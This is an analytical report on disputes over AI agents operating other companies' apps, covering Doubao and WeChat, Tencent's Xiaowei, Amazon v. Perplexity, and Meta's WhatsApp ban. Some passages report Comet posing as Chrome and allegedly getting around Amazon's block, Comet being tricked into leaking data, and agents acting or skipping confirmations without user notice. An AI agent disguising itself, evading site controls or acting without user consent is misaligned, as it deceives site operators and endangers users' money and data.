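If no customers use agents, a bank can reasonably stop every session that looks automated, since half of those sessions are thefts. Once customers start using agents, the same rule would stop 10,000 honest customers a day to catch the same 100 thieves. ByteDance's promise to leave payments to the user would limit the damage, but the bank had no way to check that ByteDance was keeping it.

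If an honest agent identified itself with a digital signature that thieves could not forge, the bank could set those 10,000 sessions aside and go back to its old rule for the rest. Banks would still have to decide what a signed agent may do, and a thief could still trick a signed agent. But the signature would largely remove the banks' strongest objection, which is to agents in disguise. Doubao's method did not include such a signature.

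WeChat also argued that letting an agent read a user's chats violates the privacy of the other people in them, who never agreed to it. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to Tencent's own agent, Xiaowei. It drafts replies in private and group chats using what people have written there, without the agreement of the other participants.

Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, called assistants that record the screen "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", according to Caixin's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers' AI Assistants* (2026). Yet 卫夕指北 spent a day with Xiaowei, WeChat's own agent, in June 2026 and found that it operated many mini-programs by reading the screen (*微信6年来最大改版*). But Xiaowei stays inside WeChat, while Doubao could see the whole phone, and Xiaowei needs the consent of the businesses behind the mini-programs. Whether reading the screen is irresponsible therefore depends on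 how much the agent can see and who has agreed to it.

### How good was the commercial argument?

Doubao's defenders thought that the app owners were protecting their income. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had taken a bite of someone else's cake and might want all of it. Taobao earns money when people browse, because it can show them advertisements and products they were not looking for. An agent that only checks the price of one kettle in three shops may not see these extra products, and does not buy them. If people start every errand by speaking to Doubao, ByteDance decides which shop they reach.

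This explains Taobao's reaction well but the banks' poorly. A bank makes little from the time people spend in its app, so it had less reason to invent a security problem. Games raise a different concern, because an assistant that plays *Honor of Kings* for its owner spoils the game for everyone else. ByteDance itself mentioned fairness when it cut back Doubao's functions in games. WeChat had both security and commercial motives, since it had private messages to protect and was preparing its own agent.

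ByteDance was not neutral, because it owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which has a large shopping business. Nobody outside ByteDance could be sure that Doubao would compare Douyin's prices fairly with Taobao's. Sacks reports a proposal to treat such agents as gatekeepers and forbid Doubao from sending users to Douyin's shops. Most of the phone makers ByteDance approached refused to give Doubao such deep access, for both competitive and security reasons.

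Security concerns justified restricting Doubao in December 2025, especially for the banks, because it had full control of the phone and apps could not recognise it. Security is a weaker reason to block an agent that identifies itself, asks for a narrow permission and leaves payments to the user. If a company also blocks that kind of agent while its own does the same job, a commercial motive becomes much more likely.

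### Rules for agents that use other companies' apps

A Chinese standards body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines on the very day the phone went on sale. Lv and colleagues report that under these guidelines an agent must not get around another app's checks by imitating a user. The idea is dual authorisation, in which both the user and the app's owner have to agree before an agent may act. (Amazon was then making a similar demand in an American court, in its case against the AI company Perplexity.)

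Dual authorisation would have protected the banks, but it would also have let Taobao block any agent that compares its prices. Some in China argue instead that the data on a phone belongs to the user, who has already consented by giving the agent a task. That approach would remove Taobao's veto, but also the banks' protection. A compromise would be to let a company block an agent from its app only for published security reasons that apply equally to the company's own agent.

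The guidelines came from an industry committee and were not legally binding. Sacks, who visited Beijing just after the launch, heard from industry contacts that regulators wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding how to intervene. Meanwhile, Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University proposed requiring agents to return control to the user before a risky step such as a transfer, and an alliance of financial technology companies issued its own recommendations.

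Other assistants besides Doubao had problems too. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute tested six smartphones with AI agents and found that some agents read private content and pressed buttons without notifying the user. They did this through accessibility features, which exist to help disabled people operate a phone. Some phones left the feature on after hailing a taxi, while others switched it off when the task was done. 钛媒体 reports that by October 2026 China had approved work on a mandatory national standard for agent security, with requirements for clear authorisation and a traceable record of what an agent does. Such a record would help after a theft or a mistaken order, but it would not settle whether WeChat may block a rival's agent.

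### How Xiaowei orders a coffee

Tencent responded to Doubao with an agent that gets the shop's permission first. On 20 June 2026 Tencent widened a small test of this agent, Xiaowei, which opens from an icon in the corner of WeChat. 金融界's *微信AI助手“小微”灰度上线，可通过文字或语音对话操作微信原生功能* (2026) describes an assistant that takes spoken or written requests to change settings, send messages, make calls, order takeaways and build a small personal tool from a one-sentence description. Users can manage what it remembers in its settings.

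WeChat's developer documentation explains what happens when someone asks for a latte with less sugar:

1. A model on WeChat's servers loads the shop's "skill", a manual of what the mini-program can do and in what order.
2. The model picks the function that creates an order. WeChat runs it on the user's phone, confirms who the user is and passes the order to the shop's own server.
3. The shop's server sends back the details. The model reads them and has the phone show them on a card.
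4. The user taps to confirm the payment.
5. The model calls the payment function, and WeChat's checkout opens.
6. A second card shows whether the payment went through.

On 3 July 2026 Tencent barred the functions that the model runs in the background from requesting a payment, according to WeChat's change log. The request must come from a card the user can see or from a page of the mini-program. The same rule now applies to choosing an address, picking a photo or making a phone call. The payment change should make it harder for the model to spend money without the user noticing, whether by mistake or because someone has manipulated it.

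This arrangement is safer than Doubao's in several ways. The shop has agreed to it, the shop's functions accept only defined inputs, and the agent doesn't have to guess which button means "buy". But Tencent's model handles every step, including the request, the shop's reply and the result of the payment. Tencent therefore gets the same overview of a Xiaowei user's shopping that ByteDance got when a Doubao user compared three shops.

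Safety also depends partly on how carefully each shop writes its manual. Developers have to refer to drinks and branches by number, because a model might misunderstand a name. 钛媒体 adds that a function's reply should state what has happened, then what to do next, including that the model must wait for the user to confirm. If the reply contains only an instruction to show a card, the model may skip the confirmation. This is a little alarming, and it makes the July change look wise.

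Reviewers found that Xiaowei handled short errands such as coffee fairly well but did noticeably worse on tasks of more than three steps. Errors compound, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a three-step task 86% of the time and a ten-step task 60% of the time. Many mini-programs also required the user to finish the task by hand. For example, 卫夕指北 had to open the mini-program for the last step of buying a cinema ticket.

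### Connecting a business, and staying out

On 8 June 2026 Tencent published guidelines for businesses that want Xiaowei to use their mini-programs. Businesses can use either or both of two methods.

A business turns on automatic mode by ticking a box. When WeChat next reviews the mini-program, it reads the source code, works out what the pages do, and lets its AI operate them directly. This requires almost nothing of the business, but the business can't decide how the AI interprets or presents what it sells. If the customer never opens a page, the business also can't show advertisements there, which hurts small companies that depend on advertising income.

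In development mode, the business splits its mini-program into separate functions, such as finding a branch, choosing a drink and placing an order, and writes a manual explaining how they fit together. 腾讯云's *用微信云开发,将你的小程序快速接入微信 AI 生态* (2026) offers templates for tasks such as ordering drinks and joining a shop's queue. Tencent then scores the result and requires at least 80 points each for service delivery, ease of interaction and technical performance, and at least 60 for the range of situations covered.

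Under the guidelines, WeChat's AI also cannot recommend or call a mini-program that has not connected. A system based on consent can hardly avoid a rule like this, because an agent that operated mini-programs without permission would be doing what Tencent accused Doubao of. According to Coinlive, a business that does not connect keeps its existing services unchanged, so customers can still open its mini-program by hand.

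But Tencent's rule covers recommending as well as calling, and the need for consent explains only the limit on calling. Xiaowei could tell a user that a good noodle shop nearby has not connected and let the user open its page, just as a search engine lists shops that have no agreement with it. Leaving unconnected shops out gives them a reason to connect, which gets stronger as more people order through Xiaowei. A shop could ignore Xiaowei if only one in 50 customers ordered through it, but connecting would hardly be optional if half did.

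Connecting to Xiaowei doesn't guarantee a business any orders. Tencent has published the scores a business needs to qualify, but not how Xiaowei chooses among those that do. Kakao Mobility's drivers similarly could see their own calls but not the rule that allocated them. A business also has no clear way to tell whether Xiaowei brought in a sale or the customer would have bought anyway, so it can't easily judge whether connecting was worthwhile.

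Large companies connected first. Trip.com had done so by mid-April, nearly two months before the guidelines came out, and other early partners included JD.com, Meituan, the taxi company Didi and KFC. At the end of October, Tencent had still not opened the review process for development mode to everyone else, so a small café could either use automatic mode or prepare its functions and wait.

Small businesses may also gain from Xiaowei. 虎嗅网 points out that many useful mini-programs failed because nobody knew about them, and that an agent can bring customers to services they have never heard of. A new café with a clear manual might compete with a famous one, at least if Tencent ranks by quality. Customers might not notice which café made their coffee, which would help newcomers but hurt a café that has spent years building a name.

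Shops that connect to WeChat's agent can't easily reuse that work elsewhere. WeChat built its own version of the Model Context Protocol because the standard one did not suit mini-programs, and a manual written for WeChat works only there. If other agents adopt their own versions, each shop will have to write and maintain several manuals. A chain like KFC can pay for that, but a noodle shop will probably write one only for WeChat. Its owner would then be locked in to WeChat without having signed an exclusive contract.

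Tencent will also need to earn money from its new AI products, which reduced its operating profit by about 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, before the public test began. 虎嗅网 expects a mixture of advertising, sales commissions and subscriptions for demanding tasks, because few Chinese consumers pay for AI. Xiaowei already links to products in WeChat's own shops. If Tencent starts charging commissions and they differ between sellers, it will have a reason to steer Xiaowei's users towards those that pay more.

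### What other companies' assistants may do in WeChat

In June 2026 Tencent also began letting some outside phone assistants pass requests to WeChat, which carries them out, under a system it calls Agent-to-Agent. Honor's assistant, YOYO, was the first to use it and can send WeChat messages and start voice or video calls. Caixin reports that about half of Honor's phones in use supported this by 4 June, and that Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were to follow. Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, but Tencent had otherwise given outside assistants little access to the app, according to *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026).

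This opening shows that Tencent can admit another company's agent safely. The phone's assistant requests one specific action and never needs to see the screen, so most of the objections to Doubao do not apply. But it can request only a few actions. YOYO can tell a friend that its owner is running late, for example, but it can't order coffee, as Xiaowei can. Tencent might allow more after a cautious start. If it doesn't, other companies' agents will have access only to a part of WeChat that earns Tencent little, and not to the part where people spend money.

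Tencent's managers want phone makers to be neutral. They think an operating system should not take over an app's functions without permission, 虎嗅网 reports. 虎嗅网 also regards Siri, Google's Gemini and the phone makers' assistants as Xiaowei's real rivals. Phone makers have power over WeChat because they choose the default assistant. But mini-programs depend on WeChat much as WeChat depends on the phone, so a taxi company could ask Tencent for the same neutrality that Tencent asks of Huawei.

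Xiaowei is also starting to take part in conversations between friends. In August 2026 WeChat tested AI-written posts and comments for Moments, its social feed, according to TechNode's *WeChat tests AI-assisted writing and comments in Moments* (2026). In the next test, described in TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026), one user's Xiaowei can contact a friend's Xiaowei to arrange a meal, compare schedules or find out whether there is any interest. The two people give permission and make the main decisions.

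The idea is attractive to anyone who has spent a week messaging four friends to arrange a dinner. An assistant could also ask whether someone is free on Friday without making it awkward to refuse. But a single company would run the agents on both sides. It would know if one friend had falsely told the other they were busy on Friday, and it could suggest a restaurant to both.

The feature could also make Xiaowei much harder to leave. A person can change the agent that buys their coffee without involving anyone else, but if their friends arrange evenings through Xiaowei, a person with a different agent has to make the arrangements themselves or hope that Tencent lets that agent join in. People find it hard to leave messaging apps for the same reason, which has not applied to shopping agents until now.

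### The rollout, and Alibaba's rival

Tencent aimed to release Xiaowei to the public in the third quarter of 2026, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). It missed that target, and on 28 October Xiaowei was still in a limited test. Tencent had not announced how many people had it, but those who did could start it from many more places in WeChat than before, including chats, search, articles and the desktop version. Tencent listed 16 such places, while an outside count came to 28.

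Xiaowei could grow extremely fast once Tencent releases it fully. 虎嗅网 estimates that 500 to 800 million of WeChat's about 1.43 billion monthly users (35% to 56%) might use it within a year. The site puts Doubao's app at 336 million monthly users. The estimate assumes that Xiaowei spreads as other WeChat features have, and people may well try an assistant once and forget about it. But Tencent can reach WeChat's users without advertising or downloads, which no independent agent in China can do.

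Alibaba started with its own shops and payment service. In January 2026 it connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao, Alipay and its travel and map services, so that people could buy things in a conversation. Qwen has detailed information about Alibaba's shops and is run by a company with an obvious interest in their sales. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) reports that Alibaba also opened Qwen to outside companies in early June, a few days before WeChat's guidelines appeared.

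KFC has worked with both, which is encouraging, and the 2021 fines make it riskier for Tencent or Alibaba to demand that a business choose between them. Shoppers can also keep both apps on one phone for free. They have good reason to, because the early partners named for Xiaowei include JD.com but no Alibaba company, so someone who asks only Xiaowei for a kettle may not hear about a cheaper one on Taobao.

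## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent

ByteDance backed down within days when WeChat and the Chinese banks blocked its phone agent. Amazon objected to a shopping agent from the American start-up Perplexity, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity did not give way. In August 2026 an appeal court had to decide whether the customer or the agent's provider accesses a shop's computers when an agent shops there.

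### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and works much like Google Chrome, but it has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes how the Assistant would look for something like a desk lamp:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on the user's computer.
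2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon's server exchanges data only with the user's computer. Perplexity says login details stay on that computer, according to *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (Sriram and Nair, 2025). But Perplexity receives screenshots taken inside the user's Amazon account, which can contain private details.

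Browsers normally identify themselves to websites in a short line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use this line to disclose when the Assistant was active, and Amazon says Comet falsely identified itself as Chrome. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and most of the dispute is about whether Amazon should be able to do so.

### From a warning letter to the appeal court

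The two companies had already clashed over an earlier product. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts that it managed. Customers could have trouble returning items because the orders were in Perplexity's accounts. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the shop until the companies agreed on terms.

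Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on 19 August. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the complaint's allegation that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version designed to get around the barrier. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string to do so. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent the lawyer's letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

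Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, after indicating at the hearing that the decision was close. The ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, put it on hold the following week.

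On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

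### Who "accesses" Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information by doing so, and that this caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. The appeal court considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The Supreme Court had explained in *Van Buren v. United States* that access means entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or a database.

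Perplexity argued that none of its machines had ever accessed Amazon's. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. Because Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, Amazon counts the Assistant's visits as Perplexity's.

Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, began with the statute's wording. It punishes "whoever" accesses a protected computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon's computers. That leaves the user and Perplexity, both of whom are involved in each click. The court held that the user accesses the computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

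This is a little like saying that someone who phones a friend in a shop and directs them to the right shelf has not entered the shop. The comparison only partly holds, because the friend can ignore the advice, while the Assistant follows the servers' instructions. The court seems to have recognised this difficulty, because it left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering.

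The court's better reason concerned criminal liability. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity, courts must read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon's computers were a crime, a customer who sent the Assistant to buy a lamp might be guilty of helping to commit it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for this.

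Two earlier cases pointed in different directions. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable because it kept causing messages to be sent within Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Power Ventures had its users' permission, as Perplexity does, and Amazon's lawyers relied heavily on the case. But the 2016 judges had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and focused on whether that access was authorised. The new panel therefore did not treat the case as settling what "access" means.

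Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court declined to find that the maker of a browser extension had accessed Facebook. The extension copied what Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Smith conceded that the Assistant appears to do more, since it moves around Amazon's site.

| Software | Who chooses the clicks | Whose computer contacts the site |
|---|---|---|
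| Safari | The user | The user's |
| BrandTotal's extension | The user | The user's |
| Comet's Assistant | Perplexity's servers, at the user's request | The user's |
| Meta's Muse | Muse, at the user's request | Meta's |

Comet resembles an ordinary browser in one column and Muse in the other. The opinion gives considerable weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. Meta could not make the same argument, because Muse browses from a computer in Meta's cloud. A court might still decide that Muse's user is the one who accesses Amazon, but it would need a different reason. For now, providers have a legal reason to run agents on the user's machine, although such an agent stops working when the user closes the laptop.

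The California law gave Amazon a better argument, because it defines access to include causing input to a computer, and Perplexity's instructions ultimately cause input to Amazon's computers. Smith accepted that this definition might be broader but held that the user had again caused the access. This is the least persuasive part of the opinion's reasoning, and it takes up only a paragraph.

### How the court weighed the harm

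To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the ban would serve the public. As evidence of harm, Amazon offered statements that the Assistant "may not select the best price", delivery method or product. Smith contrasted this with a case in which customs officers had detained goods that a company had promised to new customers with large orders. The damage to goodwill was obvious in that case, while the harm from a somewhat worse shopping trip was more abstract, and the customer had chosen to use the Assistant.

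The court also found Amazon's security evidence limited, though it accepted that the Assistant might bring some security risk to Amazon. Only one of the attacks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully and that the company had since dealt with them.

They concluded that a ban would burden Perplexity, reduce consumer choice and hold back a young technology. Much of this depended on the earlier finding that Perplexity was probably not breaking either law. If Amazon later persuades a court that Perplexity is acting unlawfully in some other way, that court will have to weigh the hardship and the public interest again.

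### What Amazon can still do

Amazon does not have to let Comet in. The Ninth Circuit refused to order Perplexity to stay out, but Amazon may still detect the Assistant and block it if it can. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. An agent in the cloud is probably easier to detect than one on a customer's laptop, because its requests come from the provider's computers.

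Amazon can also use its contract with the customer, since a footnote in the opinion says that the ruling does not affect its ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin reports that Muse's users now see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Perplexity won by arguing that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, but on that argument the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms. A shop that could not sue the agent's provider could still threaten to close the customer's account. For many people, closure would mean losing their order history and stored payment details as well as the agent.

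The court also did not address whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as interfering with someone's property. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. The facts are unclear, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. Amazon might win against Perplexity in a similar way.

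Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what each provider does to help its agent, and to treat the provider itself as the one acting if it helps enough. Nobody yet knows how much help is enough, so a company designing an agent must guess, and a large company can better afford to guess wrong.

### What each side has at stake

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable. Its systems, like those of the Chinese banks, have to distinguish a customer's software from a thief's, and an agent posing as Chrome makes this harder. Kaba cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into handing over data, and that it would follow a phishing email to a malicious site and then ask its user for banking details. According to the letter, Perplexity's terms also gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security.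 The appeal court doubted the evidence that Amazon needed an emergency ban, but these weaknesses could still harm customers.

The complaint about customer experience is weaker. Amazon says that Comet does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way, an option that can save the customer time and reduce the number of parcels. This loss is real but small, and a customer who minds it can stop using Comet. The returns problem of 2024 is a better example for Amazon, because customers who order through someone else's account may not discover the difficulty until an item arrives broken.

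Besides asking agents to identify themselves, Amazon wants them to respect its decision about whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which, Constantin reports, Amazon thinks must respect a restaurant's refusal. Perplexity prefers to compare the agent to an employee and, according to CX Dive, says Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". The employee comparison suits Comet fairly well, because the Assistant uses the customer's own account and the customer remains Amazon's customer. Restaurants can also object that a delivery app's courier may deliver the food cold, but shops have no such reason to refuse Comet.

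Perplexity says that Amazon's real motive is to protect its advertising. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in the previous year, about a tenth of its total. If agents did a fifth of the shopping on Amazon and ignored every sponsored listing, Amazon could lose nearly $14 billion a year in advertising revenue. It might recover some of that by charging sellers higher commissions, but the loss would be large enough to explain a lawsuit even if Comet were perfectly secure.

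Amazon also has its own agents to protect. Rufus, its shopping assistant, recommended products and managed carts. Customers had to click an icon to reach Rufus, but Alexa for Shopping, which replaced it in May 2026, answers by default in the main search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Another Amazon agent, Buy for Me, completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app. Under the rule Amazon proposes for Muse, Buy for Me should identify itself to those retailers and leave out any that decline.

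In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules against more of OpenAI's crawlers, including "ChatGPT-User", which fetches live information for ChatGPT. Such rules block crawlers by name, so they work only on crawlers that identify themselves. Honest identification was therefore not enough to gain access, at least for a crawler, and Perplexity had some reason to expect that Amazon would block its agent if the agent identified itself. This doesn't excuse disguising the agent, but it makes Amazon's appeal to transparency less convincing.

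Amazon may not intend to exclude outside agents permanently. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* notes that the company has signalled openness to working with them and has advertised for someone with experience in the field. Amazon already does business with Perplexity, which has committed to spending hundreds of millions on Amazon's cloud services, according to Srinivas in The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has also invested in Perplexity. Amazon seems willing to deal with agent companies as long as it sets the terms of their access to its store.

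### Who gains from a veto, and who from open entry

A shop's right to refuse agents helps the shop's own agent most. Suppose a household makes 100 purchases a year, 40 of them on Amazon. If Amazon refuses an outside agent, that agent can still make the 60 purchases at other shops. Amazon's agent can make the 40 on Amazon and can also buy from half of the other shops through Buy for Me.

| | Purchases an outside agent can make | Purchases Amazon's agent can make |
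|---|---|---|
| Amazon blocks outside agents | 60 | 70 |
| Amazon admits them | 100 | 70 |

If the household wants only one agent, the block makes Amazon's agent the more useful choice, even if it is worse at finding good lamps. Amazon would then control both the largest shop and the agent that people use in other shops. Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet, not the back end.

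Open entry removes this advantage and gives a start-up like Perplexity a chance, but it also helps Meta, which needs the help less. Meta's agent, Muse, placed more orders than any other agent on Forter's network two months after Amazon began blocking it. If Muse also had free access to Amazon, it would leave rivals fewer gaps to fill, and an agent that can buy everywhere could become the gatekeeper that the shops feared.

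The right to refuse such an agent protects most shops poorly. A shop with sales of €1 million and a profit of 10% might get 30% of its orders through one agent. If the agent's provider demands a fee of 5% on those orders, the shop pays €15,000. If it refuses and those customers buy elsewhere, it loses €30,000 in profit. It will therefore pay, and would do so even if the fee were 9%. Amazon can refuse because many of its customers will come back and shop there themselves, so the right to refuse helps most the company that already has the most power over its customers.

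Letting shops veto agents can also lead to alliances between large companies. An analyst at Forrester speculated in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* that OpenAI might hand its checkout over to Amazon, giving the pair "massive market power". In September 2026, TechSpot still listed OpenAI's agents among those Amazon was working to block. But a shop that can choose which agents to admit has an obvious reason to pick a partner with hundreds of millions of users over a start-up.

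The block has one benefit for users, though it is probably unintended. Someone who likes Muse but also shops on Amazon has to keep a second way of buying things, which they can fall back on if Muse fails. But they also have to compare Muse's prices with Alexa's themselves, which is the sort of chore they got an agent to avoid.

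## WhatsApp: a messaging service closed to rival assistants

Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop in September 2026. Meta had already done much the same to other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp, the leading messaging app in Europe. It banned them in October 2025, and in March 2026 offered to readmit them for a fee. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in free of charge while it investigates.

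### An assistant in the contact list

Businesses connect their computers to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. A shop can use it to send order notifications and answer customers' questions. AI companies also used it to let people chat with their assistants. A person added the assistant as a contact and sent it a message, WhatsApp passed the message to the AI company's servers, and the answer appeared in the chat. The user did not need to install anything, and ChatGPT did not require an account.

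The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that some companies depended on WhatsApp much more than others. Luzia, a Spanish assistant for study and everyday tasks, started on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023 and had no app of its own until January 2024. Poke, made by the start-up The Interaction Company of California, works only through messaging apps, and in Europe mainly through WhatsApp. It connects to the user's email, calendar and files, and can reschedule a meeting or book a trip in response to a short text, so it is already a kind of personal agent. ChatGPT was already the most widely used assistant in the world when it joined WhatsApp in December 2024.

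Meta had encouraged these companies from 2022 by promoting conversations with AI chatbots as the future of WhatsApp and giving developers tools to build them. At first it charged for the conversations. Luzia's owner paid about $5,000 a month soon after the launch and over $1 million a month just over a year later. In November 2024 Meta made "service messages", which include an assistant's replies, free for all businesses.

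Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025 on much better terms than rival assistants had. It installed Meta AI for everyone, with an icon on the main screen and access from the search bar, and later offered it whenever someone forwarded a message. In July Italy opened a case about this special treatment. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) warned that users could become "locked in" to Meta AI, because its answers get more useful as people give it more information.

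### From a ban to a fee to an order

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses to bar AI companies from the interface if AI was the main thing they offered there. A restaurant could still take orders with a chatbot, but OpenAI would have to withdraw ChatGPT. Meta reserved the right to decide whether AI was a company's main offering, and that discretion could matter a lot for an agent like Poke, which both answers questions and books trips. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. OpenAI offered to help pay for the infrastructure, and Luzia's owner asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message, but neither succeeded.

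Italy acted first by imposing interim measures, binding orders that a competition authority issues before its investigation ends. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) announced on 24 December that Meta must suspend the new terms in Italy. Brazil's competition authority issued a similar order in January, according to PPC Land.

The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Quartz (2026) reports that three companies had complained: Poke's developer, the French start-up Agentik and an unnamed Spanish company. In February the Commission sent Meta formal charges and said it intended to impose interim measures. Meta lifted the ban on 4 March but introduced a fee for rival assistants.

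The European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* describes the fee as equivalent in effect to the ban and extends the investigation to Italy. Meta then offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. Two days later Poke said it would return to WhatsApp in Europe, according to *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026).

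### The legal test

To impose interim measures, the European Commission must find an infringement of competition law "at first sight", which is a lower standard of proof than in a final decision. It must also show that the matter is urgent because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how the Commission thinks the case meets both conditions.

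The Commission alleges that Meta abused a dominant position, so it first had to find that Meta has one. It concluded that WhatsApp has made Meta dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. According to the law firm Steptoe, this finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and strong network effects. People use WhatsApp because their friends do, so a better messaging app has trouble attracting users.

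Dominance is legal, but in the Commission's view Meta abused it by refusing rivals access to infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. Meta's lawyers and the Commission disagree about nearly everything that follows from this, including how much the assistants needed WhatsApp.

### Useful or indispensable?

In a statement quoted by Total Telecom, Meta argues that assistants have many other routes to users, including app stores, operating systems, devices, websites and industry partnerships. It denies that the WhatsApp interface is a key channel for chatbots.

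ChatGPT's history supports Meta's position. It became the most popular assistant through its own website, two years before it joined WhatsApp. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 describes WhatsApp as a convenient place for new users to try ChatGPT before they move to OpenAI's own app. Poke's developer told the Italian authority that without WhatsApp it could not reach people as efficiently and effectively, which is a weaker claim than being unable to reach them at all. Poke also works through ordinary text messages.

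But Meta's conduct suggests WhatsApp is an exceptionally good route. Meta told investors in April 2025 that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of its other apps. The same OpenAI document gives countering Meta's "distribution advantage" on WhatsApp as a defensive reason for being there. In Italy in November 2025, Meta AI had between 500,000 and 1 million daily users on WhatsApp, and ChatGPT had between 50,000 and 500,000. (The authority published ranges to protect business secrets.) These figures don't show how many people would have chosen Meta AI if both assistants had been equally easy to find.

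How much this matters legally depends on which precedent applies. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, a dominant company normally has to share its infrastructure only if rivals cannot do without it. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains that the test is strict because companies that had to share on demand might invest less in infrastructure.

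The EU's top court set an easier test in 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using apps on a car's screen. Google had kept out the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging stations. According to Clifford Chance's (2025) summary of the ruling, the strict test does not apply to digital platforms created for sharing with other companies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that this clearly covers WhatsApp's business interface, which exists only to let outside companies in.

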